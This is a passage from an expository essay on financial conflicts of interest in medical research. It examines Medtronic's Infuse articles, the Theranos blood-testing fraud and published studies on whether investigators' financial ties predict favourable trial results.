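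In May 2012 the Justice Department closed a four-year investigation into the marketing of Infuse without finding wrongdoing. Medtronic had paid $40 million in 2006 to settle whistleblower lawsuits without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Star Tribune's *Medtronic's pull influenced Infuse articles, report finds* (2012). Former employees had alleged that the company courted doctors with lucrative consulting deals and perks.

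Zdeblick told Carreyrou that he was a minor author of two Infuse articles and saw them only at a late stage. Haid said the money had not affected his judgment. Boden said he had written two early articles without input from Medtronic, had told his university about his consulting, and had received most of his money later. But he was also an author of the 2007 Amplify article, and by then he was receiving large royalties.

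Glassman and Dimar said they had edited their articles themselves and had reported Infuse's adverse effects in many other papers. The record partly supports them. Glassman co-wrote a 2006 paper on complications from high doses of rhBMP-2 in the neck, published two years before the FDA's warning.

Zdeblick also defended the science in a television interview, saying that all the complications mentioned to him, apart from sterility, came from unapproved operations. He added that "if something's not statistically different, it's the same". That is a mistake, and a serious one in small trials. Suppose, using invented numbers, that six of 70 men become sterile with Infuse and one of 70 with hip bone. The rate is six times as high with Infuse, but the difference is not statistically significant by a standard test because the trial is too small to settle the question.

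### Two reanalyses of the same patients

Carragee had published the review in a journal he edited, and Zdeblick called him a crusader. Medtronic made a better check possible by releasing its data. It gave Yale University $2.5 million to commission two independent reviews, one from the University of York in England and one from Oregon Health & Science University.

*Comparison of two independent systematic reviews of trials* (Low, Ross and colleagues, 2017) describes how the project worked. Each of the two review teams received individual patient records from 17 trials, covering 1,077 patients given rhBMP-2 and 1,014 in control groups. Neither team saw the other's methods or results before publication, and all their questions to Medtronic went through Yale. The reviewers of the draft reports included a Medtronic representative. Both teams published in June 2013.

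The York and Oregon reviews had 11 randomised trials in common but combined them differently. York pooled all types of operation, while Oregon analysed most outcomes separately for each type. The table shows how often each outcome occurred with rhBMP-2 relative to the control group. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and the brackets give the range of values reasonably compatible with the data.

| Outcome | York | Oregon |
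| --- | --- | --- |
| Successful fusion at 24 months | 1.14 (1.03 to 1.25) | Between the vertebrae from the front: 1.05 (0.88 to 1.24). Alongside them from behind: 1.16 (0.96 to 1.41) |
| Cancer by 24 months | Not reported | 3.45 (1.98 to 6.00) |
| Cancer by 48 months | 1.98 (0.86 to 4.54) | 1.82 (0.84 to 3.95) |

The York and Oregon teams disagreed less about the size of the protein's effect than their conclusions suggest. The York team concluded that the protein improved fusion, while the Oregon team concluded that it had no proven advantage. But Oregon's two estimates lie on either side of York's, and their uncertainty ranges are wider mainly because each estimate covers fewer patients.

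Higher fusion rates did not help patients much. York considered the reduction in pain too small to matter clinically, and found more pain soon after surgery. Oregon found a small reduction in back pain at 24 months after operations from the front, but no statistically significant reduction after operations from behind.

The cancer results are uncertain. Oregon's ratio at 24 months is large but based on few cases of several cancers, and by 48 months neither team's result was statistically significant. York called the evidence inconclusive. Neither team found that higher doses had different effects, which weakens Carragee's suggestion that higher doses led to more cancer.

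The reanalyses support Carragee's charge of under-reporting more strongly than his claims about the product's danger. The University of York team stated that the published literature had only partially reported adverse events. The Oregon team found that early articles had misrepresented both benefits and harms, through selective reporting and repeated publication of the same data. It also confirmed that wound complications and trouble swallowing were more common when Infuse was used in neck operations. But neither team showed that Infuse was 10 to 50 times as risky as a hip bone graft.

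Both teams could analyse only what investigators had recorded, so they could not recover complications that surgeons had never written down. The trials had poor methods for detecting harms, and the people assessing outcomes generally knew which treatment each patient had received.

### The surgeons' income and the company's control

There is much more direct evidence that the company controlled the text than that royalties influenced the surgeons. A marketing executive advised against including a full list of adverse events, and the article was published without one. None of the published emails shows a surgeon agreeing to leave out a harm to protect his royalties.

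The president and first vice president of the North American Spine Society said that payments to the 13 studies' lead authors ranged from $1.7 million to $64 million, as McCarthy (2012) reports in *US firm accused of manipulating journal articles and paying millions to authors*. All 13 articles attributed no harm to the protein, so the best-paid authors were no more favourable on this point than the others. But even the smallest payment was large, and a comparison that might isolate the effect of payment would need authors who received nothing.

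Medtronic also lost track of harms in a study that no surgeon was writing up. It stopped the study of 3,647 Infuse patients in 2008 but did not report 1,045 adverse events from it to the FDA until five years later, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Medtronic*. The company said the failure was unintentional. Medtronic (2016) admitted that it had not properly archived the study or fully assessed whether it had to report the events, but said the events did not change what was known about the product's safety. It found the data in 2013, more than a year after it had sent Yale its trial records, so the two teams probably never had the data.

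Still, Medtronic needed the surgeons' consent to publish the articles in their names. An author could have insisted on including the table of adverse events or taken his name off the paper. Income from the company gave him a reason to do neither, though enthusiasm for the protein may have been reason enough. Neil Kahanovitz, a surgeon who wrote a commentary on the Haid trial at the time, thought its authors had been "overwhelmed by their enthusiasm" for the protein.

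Most of the documented distortion therefore came from the company's control of the text. The surgeons' income probably made them more willing to accept that control, but the evidence does not show how much more. A ban on owning shares would have prevented little of this, since RYOrtho mentions only one author who held Medtronic stock. If the journals had required a full table of adverse events and given outside analysts the trial data, readers could have seen many of the missing harms, whatever the surgeons earned.

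## Theranos and the testing of its own blood analyser

Hardly anyone outside Theranos, a Californian blood-testing company, could test its analyser, whereas surgeons who used Infuse could at least see how their own patients did. Elizabeth Holmes founded the company in 2003, after leaving Stanford in her second year, and ran it until 2018. She said the analyser could do fast, cheap and accurate tests on a few drops of blood from a finger, instead of the larger samples that laboratories draw from a vein. Theranos began offering tests to the public in Walgreens pharmacies in September 2013.

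### Twelve tests on the Edison

The Edison was the only Theranos machine that tested patients' blood. It could handle only one sample at a time and one type of chemistry. Holmes hoped that a more versatile machine, the miniLab, would handle the other types, but Theranos never used it on patients.

Theranos advertised more than 200 tests. The US financial regulator, the SEC (2018), alleged in a complaint against Holmes and the company that they actually ran them like this:

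| Where Theranos ran the test | Number of tests |
| --- | --- |
| The Edison | 12 at most |
| Other makers' machines, modified to take finger-prick samples | About 50 to 60 |
| Standard machines, or outside laboratories | More than 100 |

Theranos's engineers began modifying other makers' machines in July 2013, two months before the launch. Judge Nguyen (2025) also gives the figure of 12 in the ruling on Holmes's criminal appeal, *USA v. Holmes*.

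Finger-prick blood caused problems on any machine. Adam Rosendorff, the laboratory's director, testified that red blood cells burst more often in these samples, and their spilled contents distort some measurements. Theranos kept promising Walgreens that fewer than 10% of customers would need blood drawn from a vein, but the share never fell below 40%, according to the *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2023), the prosecution's account of the trial evidence.

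Holmes and her deputy, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, hid the other makers' machines from visitors. Important guests gave a sample in a room with an Edison or a miniLab. The device ran what staff called a "null protocol", which made it appear to be testing the sample when it was not, and employees tested some of the samples elsewhere on other makers' machines.

### What Holmes and Balwani stood to lose

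After a change to the share structure in early 2014, Holmes owned just over half of Theranos and held more than 99% of the votes. Penn had let James Wilson keep a large stake in Genovo only without voting rights, whereas Holmes had voting control and the final say over the laboratory. Her salary was between about $200,000 and $390,000 a year, which was trivial compared with the estimated value of her shares. *Forbes* called her the youngest self-made woman billionaire in 2014, estimated her fortune at $4.5 billion in 2015 and cut the estimate to zero in June 2016. She never sold any stock. According to the SEC's *Elizabeth Holmes, et al. and Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani*, she agreed in March 2018 to give up voting control and part of her equity to settle the agency's case.

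Balwani was in a relationship with Holmes from 2004 to 2016. He joined Theranos in 2009, when it was nearly out of money, after guaranteeing a multimillion-dollar line of credit for it. He became president and chief operating officer and oversaw the patient laboratory. His lawyer told CNNMoney (2018) that he had invested millions of dollars of his own money and "never benefited financially" from his work there. But someone who has put millions into a company has a strong reason to want its product to pass its tests, even if he never profits.

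In November 2013 Balwani told Holmes that Theranos had about $15 million left. It was spending up to $2 million a week, so the money could have run out in under two months. Walgreens had made its next payment conditional on the launch. Holmes would still have had a powerful reason to start testing patients before the machine was ready even if she had owned no shares.

### How a laboratory checks a test

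To validate a new test, a laboratory first measures its precision by running the same sample many times and seeing how much the readings vary. This variation is usually expressed as the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the average. The laboratory also runs patients' samples on both the new machine and a trusted one, the reference method, to see whether the results agree. A very precise machine can still fail this comparison, because it may give the same wrong answer every time.

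Once the test is in use, staff run control samples of known concentration before they test patients. An outside body also sends proficiency samples, whose values the laboratory does not know, and grades the results.

According to the prosecution, Theranos had not validated any test for patients on any version of its own device by the launch date. Surekha Gangakhedkar, a long-serving Theranos scientist, described persistent problems with several versions. She and other scientists resigned because the company was about to use unreliable machines on patients. Holmes responded to such concerns by saying that she had made a promise to Walgreens and had little choice but to go ahead.

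### Discarded readings

Former employees, among them Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz, have said that Theranos staff threw out readings far from the others. Doing so can make an imprecise machine look precise. In an invented example, a laboratory runs ten tests on a sample whose true value is 100 and gets 97, 98, 99, 100, 100, 101, 102, 103, 70 and 130. The average is 100 and the standard deviation is about 14.3, so the coefficient of variation is about 14%. If the laboratory drops the 70 and the 130, the average is still 100, but the standard deviation falls to 2 and the coefficient of variation to 2%.

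The machine is no better than before. If each patient's sample is run once, about one patient in five will still get a result that is wrong by 30%.

A laboratory can have legitimate reasons to discard a reading. A technician may find an air bubble in the sample, or the laboratory may repeat every patient's test several times and drop extreme readings by a fixed rule. If it treats validation samples and patients' samples in exactly the same way, patients' results will also have the lower scatter seen in validation. Discarding readings is a problem when staff decide which ones to drop after seeing the numbers, or clean up the validation data in a way they will not repeat for patients.

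### Failed controls

Cheung joined Theranos straight from college and ran the control samples. She testified that the Edison failed these checks so often, and on so many different tests, that she came to consider it "highly unreliable". Staff did not use a machine for patients while it was failing, but switching machines did not reassure her, because something was causing about one check in four to fail across the whole system. If a machine fails a quarter of its checks at random, three-quarters of the failed checks will pass on a second attempt, even without repairs.

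Inspectors found that in one month, 29% of the control checks on Theranos's own devices fell outside the company's acceptable range. Fortune (2016) dates this to October 2014, while Business Insider's *Theranos failed to meet its own accuracy standards* says February 2014, though both were relaying the *Wall Street Journal*. Laboratories often set this range at two standard deviations either side of the expected value, so a working machine would fail about 5% of checks by chance. One hormone test on Theranos's Edison device failed 87% of its checks in February 2015.

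### Proficiency samples run on other machines

Mark Pandori, another of the laboratory's directors, described proficiency testing as "a neutral way to ascertain the quality" of a test. Theranos ran its proficiency samples on other manufacturers' machines but ran patients' samples for the same tests on the Edison, so a regulator could have learned nothing about the Edison from good grades. When staff ran the same tests on both kinds of machine, Pandori saw large differences. He told the jury that the numbers might look close to a layman and that it took an expert to see how far apart they were.

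The company had a partial excuse, because proficiency programmes usually grade a laboratory against others that use the same kind of machine, and nobody else had an Edison. But a laboratory in that position still has to check its accuracy some other way, and Pandori's comparison was such a check and should have stopped the company. Rosendorff testified that management was unwilling to do proper proficiency testing. FDAnews' *CMS Rebukes Theranos for Deficiencies at California Laboratory* reports that Theranos, in its public reply to the inspectors, stressed that they had made no finding of "cheating" on proficiency tests.

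### The inspection and the voided results

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees blood-testing laboratories, inspected Theranos's laboratory without notice in late 2015. In a 121-page report sent to the company in January 2016, CMS said that the laboratory's failings put patients in "immediate jeopardy". Westgard, a specialist in laboratory quality control, called it "as bad an inspection report as I have ever seen". The FDA had also visited Theranos in August and September 2015 and made 14 observations, several of them about device design and complaint handling (Brennan, 2015, *FDA Details Theranos Deficiencies in Two Form 483s*).

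Holmes blamed poor laboratory practice rather than the Edison, and she had some grounds, because the inspectors also found problems beyond the machine. Groden (2016) reports in *Theranos May Have Run Blood Tests Despite Problems With Quality* that inspectors found 81 patients had received haematology results without adequate quality control. The Edison's chemistry did not cover ordinary blood counts. Teaching slides from LSU Health Sciences Center show that an earlier inspection found fault with proficiency testing and instrument validation at the company's Arizona laboratory, which used conventional machines.

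Kingshuk Das, whom Holmes hired as laboratory director to respond to the CMS report, did not accept her explanation. After reviewing the validation reports, the control data for 2014 and 2015 and the pattern of patients' results, he told her that the machines had apparently not worked "from the very beginning". He also told her that the Edison was reporting prostate test results for women that should occur only in men. The control failures covered every Edison test and several periods, which suggests that the machine itself was at fault, not just the way the laboratory was run.

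In March 2016 Theranos voided every Edison result from 2014 and 2015, between 50,000 and 60,000 results. Holmes later said the company did this out of "an abundance of caution", while Das testified that federal rules required it. His assessment found a "possible patient impact" for every Edison test. Not every result was necessarily wrong, but some were. Theranos told one woman that she had HIV, and two later tests showed she did not. It told another that she was going to miscarry when her pregnancy was healthy.

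### The Mount Sinai comparison

Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York ran the best-known outside test of the company's results. In July 2015 they had 60 healthy adults in Phoenix give blood by finger prick to Theranos and from a vein to Quest and LabCorp, two major testing companies. They compared 22 common measurements and published the results in the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* in 2016.

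Kidd, Hoffman and colleagues found in *Evaluation of direct-to-consumer low-volume lab tests in healthy adults* that Theranos flagged results as outside the normal range 1.6 times as often as the other two services. Results differed significantly between services for 15 of the 22 measurements (68%). These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, because the researchers counted only those with less than a 0.2% probability of arising by luck, roughly the usual 5% threshold divided by the 22 measurements. BioPharma Dive noted that Theranos was also 12.5 times as likely to return no result.

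Theranos's total cholesterol readings were on average 9.3% lower than those of the other services. If those services were right, a person with a level of 210 would have got a reading of about 190 from Theranos, below the common threshold for concern of 200. Joel Dudley, the senior author, said that most of the variation was within clinically accepted ranges but that several inaccurate results would have led to wrong medical decisions, according to FDAnews' *Theranos Questions Findings That Cast a Shadow on its Tests*.

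The study measured disagreement rather than error, because it had no independent measure of anyone's true values. The 15 measurements include any on which Quest and LabCorp differed from each other. Results from 60 healthy people are also weak evidence of how a test performs in sick people, who depend on it most.

The study is even less informative about the Edison, which it may not have tested at all. Prosecutors say that Theranos had stopped using the device by July 2015, the month of the study, and its chemistry could never measure cholesterol. The researchers were probably comparing ordinary laboratory tests with finger-prick tests run on modified machines from other manufacturers. They could buy the tests at a pharmacy counter but could not choose which machine ran them.

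Theranos objected to how the researchers had collected samples. It also complained that Dudley and another author had not disclosed ties to NuMedii, a data-analysis company working in drug discovery that Theranos called a potential competitor (techyes, *Theranos comparison study labcorp quest diagnostics not reliable*). A drug-discovery company would have gained very little from a bad result for a finger-prick cholesterol test.

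### Rosendorff, Cheung and Shultz

Several employees saw the problems long before the inspectors did. Rosendorff, who ran the laboratory from April 2013 to November 2014, told Holmes and Balwani that he doubted the Edison's accuracy. He felt pressured to explain away strange results when doctors complained. He resigned after concluding that the managers cared "more about PR and fundraising than about patient care", and he took steps to preserve evidence. Balwani's dermatologist, Sunil Dhawan, replaced him, and visited the laboratory twice and worked about ten hours that year.

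Cheung left in April 2014, after about six months. Shultz, whose grandfather sat on Theranos's board, took similar concerns about quality control directly to Holmes. In 2015 Holmes and Balwani concluded that these three were probably talking to John Carreyrou, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter. Holmes tried to silence them by threatening lawsuits, but Carreyrou's first article appeared that October. At her trial, Holmes admitted that she had been "aggressive", said she regretted it, and conceded that the CMS report had vindicated what Cheung and Shultz told her in early 2014.

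It is unclear whether any of the three held stock options. If they did, they spoke up against their own financial interest. If not, their objections fit the view that people without a stake judge more freely, although they still had jobs to lose.

Unlike Holmes, Rosendorff also had a strong reason to object, because federal rules hold a laboratory's director personally responsible for its results. In a sanctions letter, CMS told Theranos that it would hold Dhawan responsible for every deficiency it had found, even though Das had since replaced him. A director who signs off a bad test risks his career, and that risk can outweigh a modest number of stock options. It did not protect patients at Theranos, because Rosendorff could resign but could not stop the testing. Holmes's lawyers later spent more than four days at her trial attacking his competence as laboratory director.

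### The verdicts

Separate juries tried Holmes and Balwani on the same indictment.

| Count | Charge | Holmes | Balwani |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Conspiracy to defraud investors | Guilty | Guilty |
| 2 | Conspiracy to defraud patients | Not guilty | Guilty |
| 3, 4 and 5 | Fraud on three investors who bought shares in late 2013 | No verdict | Guilty |
| 6, 7 and 8 | Fraud on three investors in the 2014 share offering | Guilty | Guilty |
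| 9 | Fraud on a patient | Dismissed during the trial | Guilty |
| 10, 11 and 12 | Fraud on patients | Not guilty | Guilty |

The judge sentenced Holmes to 135 months in prison and Balwani to 155, and ordered them to repay $452 million jointly. Both began their sentences in 2023. The appeal court upheld the convictions in February 2025. It agreed that parts of Das's testimony had been expert opinion, which the trial judge should have handled under stricter rules, but held the mistake harmless given the other evidence. The court later refused to rehear Holmes's case (ABC7 News, *Court denies ex-Theranos CEO Elizabeth Holmes' petition to have fraud conviction appeal*) and affirmed the convictions again on 22 December 2025 (Nguyen, 2025, *Order and Amended Opinion*). A petition for US Supreme Court review of that decision followed in May 2026.

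Holmes's acquittals on the patient counts do not mean that the tests were accurate, because those counts required proof that she had set out to defraud patients. She reached patients mostly through advertisements, whereas Balwani ran the laboratory and the evidence linked him more directly to the false results.

### Fraud and sincere belief

A fraud conviction is weak evidence for or against sincere bias, the honest misjudgment that a financial stake can encourage. The investor counts depended on whether Holmes had deliberately misled people, and many of the false statements were not about test accuracy. She told investors that the US military was using the device on helicopters and in battle, and she added drug companies' logos to reports that Theranos had written. She could have done all this while believing that the Edison worked, or that the miniLab soon would.

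Holmes's defence was that she believed in the device. She never sold a share, which fits this, though a founder's sale might also have alarmed other investors. Her habit of blaming the laboratory for bad results could well have been sincere, but the staff who ran the staged demonstrations knew that the machine was not testing the visitor's blood, so those could not have been. Belief also cannot explain her claim on television in October 2015 that every test Theranos offered could run on its own device, because by then the company was running none of its tests on it.

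Theranos is also a poor guide to how often a financial stake biases investigators without any intent to deceive. Prosecutors could bring the case because they had doctored reports, recorded calls and text messages. An investigator who sincerely convinces herself that a bad reading can be ignored leaves no such evidence and is never prosecuted.

### What outsiders could check

The case is much better evidence about what happens when a company validates its own product and outsiders have to rely on its claims. Pfizer read a Theranos report on its technology, found it "not believable" and had no meaningful dealings with the company after 2008. Schering-Plough was also dissatisfied, but neither company published its doubts, and in 2010 Holmes sent Walgreens reports bearing their logos as proof that they had endorsed the device. Johns Hopkins University also looked at the technology for Walgreens,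 but it relied on information from Theranos and never validated the machine.

The FDA normally reviews a device before a company sells it, but it had traditionally not reviewed tests that a laboratory develops for its own use. Theranos did not sell its machines, so Holmes told investors that she was seeking approval voluntarily, although FDA officials had been telling her since late 2013 that she needed it. CMS could inspect the laboratory, but prosecutors say that in 2013 Holmes led regulators along a route that included only other manufacturers' machines. Inspectors with access to the control records did not report their contents until more than two years after the launch.

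Nobody knows how many of the voided results were wrong. Theranos kept its patients' results and control data in a laboratory database. When a grand jury demanded a working copy, the government received one it could not open, and four days later the company took the original out of service. The trial judge attributed the loss of the data to deliberate acts by third parties, including Theranos's lawyers. Holmes argued that the data might have helped her, but the judge thought this was speculative. The data might equally have shown that the Edison was worse than anyone testified.

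## Do trials by investigators with financial ties come out more favourably?

Researchers have compared large numbers of published trials to see whether positive results are more common when the manufacturer has paid someone involved in the trial.

Researchers have studied two predictors of favourable trial results, sponsor funding and investigators' personal financial ties. Sponsor funding is company money that pays for the trial and usually goes to a hospital or university. Personal ties are money or equity that goes to the investigator. Most studies group shares with consulting and speaking fees, so an average for all personal ties is a poor guide to equity in particular.

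### Why the two predictors are hard to separate

Companies that pay for a trial often also pay the people who run it. *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes* (Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues, 2017) looked at drug trials published in 2013. In 84% of the company-funded trials, a lead investigator had a personal tie to the drug's maker, compared with 31% of the other trials.

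This overlap could make personal ties look important even if they had no effect. Suppose that 80% of company-funded trials and 50% of other trials are positive, and that personal ties make no difference. Take 100 trials of each kind, with ties as common as in the 2013 sample. About 83 of the 115 trials with ties would be positive (72%), against 47 of the 85 without (56%), and the difference would be due entirely to funding.

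The usual remedy is to adjust for funding. Researchers compare trials with and without financial ties among the company-funded trials, do the same among the rest, and combine the two results. A regression model can adjust for many characteristics at once.

Adjusting for funding source requires trials with and without financial ties in each funding group, and sometimes one type is nearly absent. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado (2017), in *Self-declared stock ownership and association with positive trial outcome*, found that 147 of 148 company-funded trials had at least one author with a declared conflict of interest, which left only one trial for comparison. A study can avoid this problem by counting only the lead investigators' ties, as Ahn's team did, or by examining one kind of tie at a time.

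### The 195 drug trials

Ahn and colleagues studied a random sample of 195 randomised drug trials, reported in 190 papers in leading clinical journals. They treated each paper's first and last authors as the principal investigators, because those two usually make the major decisions.

An investigator counted as having a financial tie if the drug's manufacturer had employed her or paid her for advice, speaking or travel, or if she owned its stock or had a patent related to the trial. Research grants did not count, because they go to institutions.

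The team first read the disclosures in each trial report. For each investigator, they also checked up to ten other papers, five pages of Google results, a ProPublica database of company payments to doctors, and US patent records, covering the two years before the trial's publication. They found ties for 34 investigators who had not declared them in the trial report, although the journal had given them the chance. In all, 231 of the 397 principal investigators (58%) had a tie.

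The results by trial were:

| Principal investigators | Positive trials | Other trials | Total | Share positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least one had a tie | 103 | 29 | 132 | 78% |
| None had a tie | 33 | 30 | 63 | 52% |

Studies of this kind usually report an odds ratio. The odds of an outcome are the number of times it happened divided by the number of times it did not. The odds of a positive result were 103 to 29, or 3.55, for trials with ties and 33 to 30, or 1.10, for trials without them. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.23. A ratio of 1 would have meant that the odds were the same in both groups.

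Trials with ties were about one and a half times as likely to be positive as trials without them (78% versus 52%), even though the odds ratio was 3.23. An odds ratio is close to the ratio of the percentages when an outcome is rare, but positive results are common in published trials, which makes the odds ratio much larger.

After adjustment for company funding, the odds ratio for a positive result in trials whose investigators had financial ties was 3.57 (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 7.7). If 52% of trials without ties are positive, this corresponds to about 80% of trials with ties (65% to 89%), so the data are compatible with anything from a modest difference to a very large one.

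Adjusting for funding did not shrink the association, although it would have in the invented example. Further adjustment for the trial's size, phase, comparator, blinding and other features left the ratio at 3.37 (1.4 to 7.9). When the team counted only ties that investigators had declared themselves, the ratio was 2.94 (1.4 to 6.1).

The team also used the declared ties to analyse company-funded trials and other trials separately. The odds ratio for a positive result was 3.36 (1.2 to 9.8) in company-funded trials and 2.53 (0.42 to 15) in the rest. The second interval is very wide because only about 60 trials had no company funding, and only about 19 of those had an investigator with any tie. The study therefore gives good evidence that personal ties are associated with positive results in company-funded trials, but very little evidence about other trials.

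The team used a generous definition of a positive result for trials that aim to show only that a drug is no worse than an existing one. They counted these trials as positive if the drug was not significantly worse, which can happen simply because a trial is too small to detect a difference. Ties were present in 95% of these trials, compared with 64% of those that aimed to show a drug was better. But only about a tenth of the sample was of this type, and the further adjustment accounted for the type of trial.

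Hróbjartsson and colleagues cite the study in their 2025 guide when they ask trialists to disclose conflicts of interest in their protocols. The study is mostly about fees. Consulting or advisory payments were the most common tie, reported for 39% of principal investigators, while only 41 investigators (10%) held stock. The team did not analyse stock separately, so 3.57 is not an estimate for shareholders.

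### The trials with a stockholding author

The most direct study of the question is by Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, who analysed stock separately. They collected 509 randomised trials published between January 2013 and September 2015 in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each trial compared two groups on a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the patient had a heart attack. They judged each trial's result before looking at its funding and its authors' declared interests.

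In 81 trials, at least one author declared stock in the funding company. The result favoured the tested treatment in 61 of them (75%), compared with 172 of the other 428 (40%), an unadjusted odds ratio of 4.54. Trials whose authors received fees or worked for the company also had favourable results more often. But when the researchers included all the ties and the funding source in one model, only stock was still clearly associated with favourable results.

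| Factor | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stock | 3.53 | 1.59 to 7.86 |
| Grants | 1.35 | 0.74 to 2.45 |
| Personal fees | 0.89 | 0.48 to 1.64 |
| Employment by the company | 0.79 | 0.32 to 1.96 |
| Funding entirely from companies | 1.02 | 0.57 to 1.82 |

The result for stock ownership is unlikely to be a fluke of testing many factors. Its confidence interval implies a p-value of about 0.002, which would still pass the usual 0.05 threshold after correcting for the nine factors in the model.

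This pattern would be expected if shares gave authors a stronger incentive than fees, as Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado argue. But they also warn that the different ties overlap too much to take the adjusted figures at face value.

Stock ownership as the study measured it is also very different from a founder's stake. The study counted a trial if any author held stock, so the shareholder could have been a company statistician who had no control over the trial and was listed among twenty other authors. In 76% of the company-funded trials, at least one author was a company employee. The study did not record how many shares anyone held, and one trial might barely move the share price of a company as large as Medtronic.

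Of the 81 trials with a stockholding author, 74 had only company funding, seven had mixed funding and none had only non-profit funding. Stock may therefore have been just a marker of company funding.

A rough check using the paper's totals shows that company funding cannot be the whole explanation. Of the 148 company-funded trials, 74 had a stockholding author and 74 did not. The totals don't show how many of the seven mixed-funded trials with a stockholding author were favourable, so the results for company-funded trials can only be given as ranges. Between 54 and 61 of the company-funded trials with a stockholding author were favourable (73% to 82%), against between 32 and 39 of those without one (43% to 53%), a gap of at least 20 percentage points.

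One of the paper's unadjusted odds ratios is wrong. It is given as 2.51 for mixed funding compared with non-profit funding, but 47 of 117 mixed-funded trials (40%) and 93 of 244 non-profit-funded trials (38%) were favourable, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.09. The printed figure and its interval almost exactly match a comparison of company-funded trials with mixed-funded ones, so the right number was probably printed under the wrong label. The adjusted figure for mixed funding may have the same fault. The error should not affect the result for stock, because changing the reference group for funding does not change the estimates for other factors.

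Royalties were the main tie in the Infuse trials, but only eight of the study's 509 trials had an author with royalties, too few for a comparison with equity. Three of the eight were favourable.

### Diabetes drugs and heart trials

An older study, *Factors Associated with Results and Conclusions of Trials of Thiazolidinediones* (Rattinger and Bero, 2009), examined 61 trials of pioglitazone and rosiglitazone, two type 2 diabetes drugs of the same class. Blood sugar results favoured the drug in 22 of the 26 trials (85%) whose corresponding author, the contact for questions about the paper, had a financial tie to its maker, compared with 20 of the other 35 (57%). The odds ratio was 4.12, with a very wide confidence interval of 1.05 to 19.53. The association with the trials' written conclusions was weaker and not statistically significant.

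Company employees account for almost all of this difference. Fifteen of the 26 corresponding authors with ties worked for the drug's maker, and all 15 of their trials were favourable. Seven of the other 11 trials were favourable (64%), close to the 57% among trials without such a tie. Eleven trials are too few to rule out an effect of fees or shares on outside investigators, but the study provides almost no evidence for one.

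The choice of comparator could also have distorted the result. The drug did better than a placebo in 27 of 28 comparisons, but better than another diabetes drug in only 15 of 33. If company authors ran more of the placebo trials, that alone could produce the association. Rattinger and Bero had planned to adjust for such differences but decided that their sample was too small.

The main contrary evidence comes from cardiology. The American College of Cardiology's *Authors’ Self-Declared Financial Conflicts of Interest Do Not Impact the Results* (2013) summarises Aneja and colleagues' study of cardiovascular trials published in three leading journals between 2000 and early 2008. Results were favourable in 60.5% of the trials whose authors declared a financial conflict and in 59.5% of those whose authors did not. The odds ratio was 1.04, and adjustment did not change the conclusion.

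The study was big enough to detect a large association. It covered 550 articles, nearly three times as many trials as Ahn's sample. Its counts imply a confidence interval of about 0.7 to 1.5 for the odds ratio, well below 3.

Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado suggest that authors in those years often failed to declare their interests. Hidden ties would make the two groups look more alike, but they don't convincingly explain a result this close to zero. If ties really tripled the odds of a favourable result, the 60.5% figure for trials with declared ties would imply that only about 34% of trials without any ties were favourable. About 96% of the apparently unconflicted trials would then need to have had hidden ties to bring their figure up to 59.5%.

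More likely, the association really was weaker in these trials. Large heart trials often count deaths and heart attacks, which leave less room for judgment than a pain score or a psychiatric rating. Ahn's sample included only 31 cardiovascular trials, according to TCTMD's *Conflicting Results*, so it cannot show whether cardiology is different.

Aneja's team also found no association between company funding and favourable outcomes in cardiovascular trials. However, Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado cite an earlier study of cardiovascular trials from 2000 to 2005 in which company-funded trials did report more favourable outcomes.

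Most other comparisons have found an association with authors' ties. *Differences in the reporting of conflicts of interest and sponsorships* (Heymann, Su and Faggion, 2024) cites two studies. In one, of treatments in two leading medical journals, the odds of a positive result were 2.35 times as high when authors had a conflict of interest (1.08 to 5.09). In the other, of dental trials, the odds ratio ranged from 2.40 to 9.19 depending on how the researchers defined a conflict. Because the definition can change the ratio nearly fourfold, small differences between these studies don't mean much.

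### Company funding

Far more research exists on funding. The standard review is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, published by Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. They reviewed 75 papers, each of which compared many studies, and concluded that drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer had more favourable results and conclusions than studies with other sponsors.

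Across 25 of the papers that Heymann and colleagues quote, company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report favourable efficacy results. This is a ratio of percentages, not odds. If half of other studies were favourable, about 64% of company-sponsored ones would be, giving an odds ratio of about 1.7.

The review also checked whether studies' conclusions agreed with their results. Agreement was 0.83 times as common in company-sponsored studies as in other studies (0.70 to 0.98), based on six papers. If 90% of other studies drew conclusions that matched their results, about 75% of company-sponsored ones would. The drug's real merits cannot explain this difference, because a better drug should produce better results but should not make the conclusions more favourable than the results.

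Counting favourable studies does not show how much better a drug appears to be. According to Global Family Doctor's *557 Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes*, nineteen papers compared the size of the drugs' effects, but their findings varied, and the reviewers could not combine the results because the papers reported their data differently.

The two predictors are easily confused. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado cite a 2003 review by Bekelman, Li and Gross as evidence about authors' conflicts of interest, while the economist Tamar Oostrom, whose study is described below, cites it as evidence about funding.

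Trials can also favour a drug less when a competitor funds them. In Rattinger and Bero's sample, the conclusions favoured the diabetes drug in 26 of 30 trials with funding from its maker, but in only one of six funded by a competitor. Six trials are very few, but the contrast shows why it matters which company pays, a difference that grouping all company funding together hides.

More recent work mostly compares company-funded trials with each other. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with company funding, of which 364 (89%) favoured the sponsor's product. Results were favourable in 92% of trials funded only by companies and 80% of those with mixed funding. The figures were 91% for trials with an author from industry and 79% for those without. The odds ratio is 2.9 for both comparisons, but each gap is only about 12 percentage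 points, about half the 26 points in Ahn's sample. The study did not adjust the two comparisons for each other.

*Conclusions of clinical trials assessing monoclonal antibodies and sponsored by pharmaceutical industry* found wholly favourable conclusions in 63 of 82 trials. It included no trials with other funding for comparison, so this high proportion is little evidence that sponsorship affected the conclusions.

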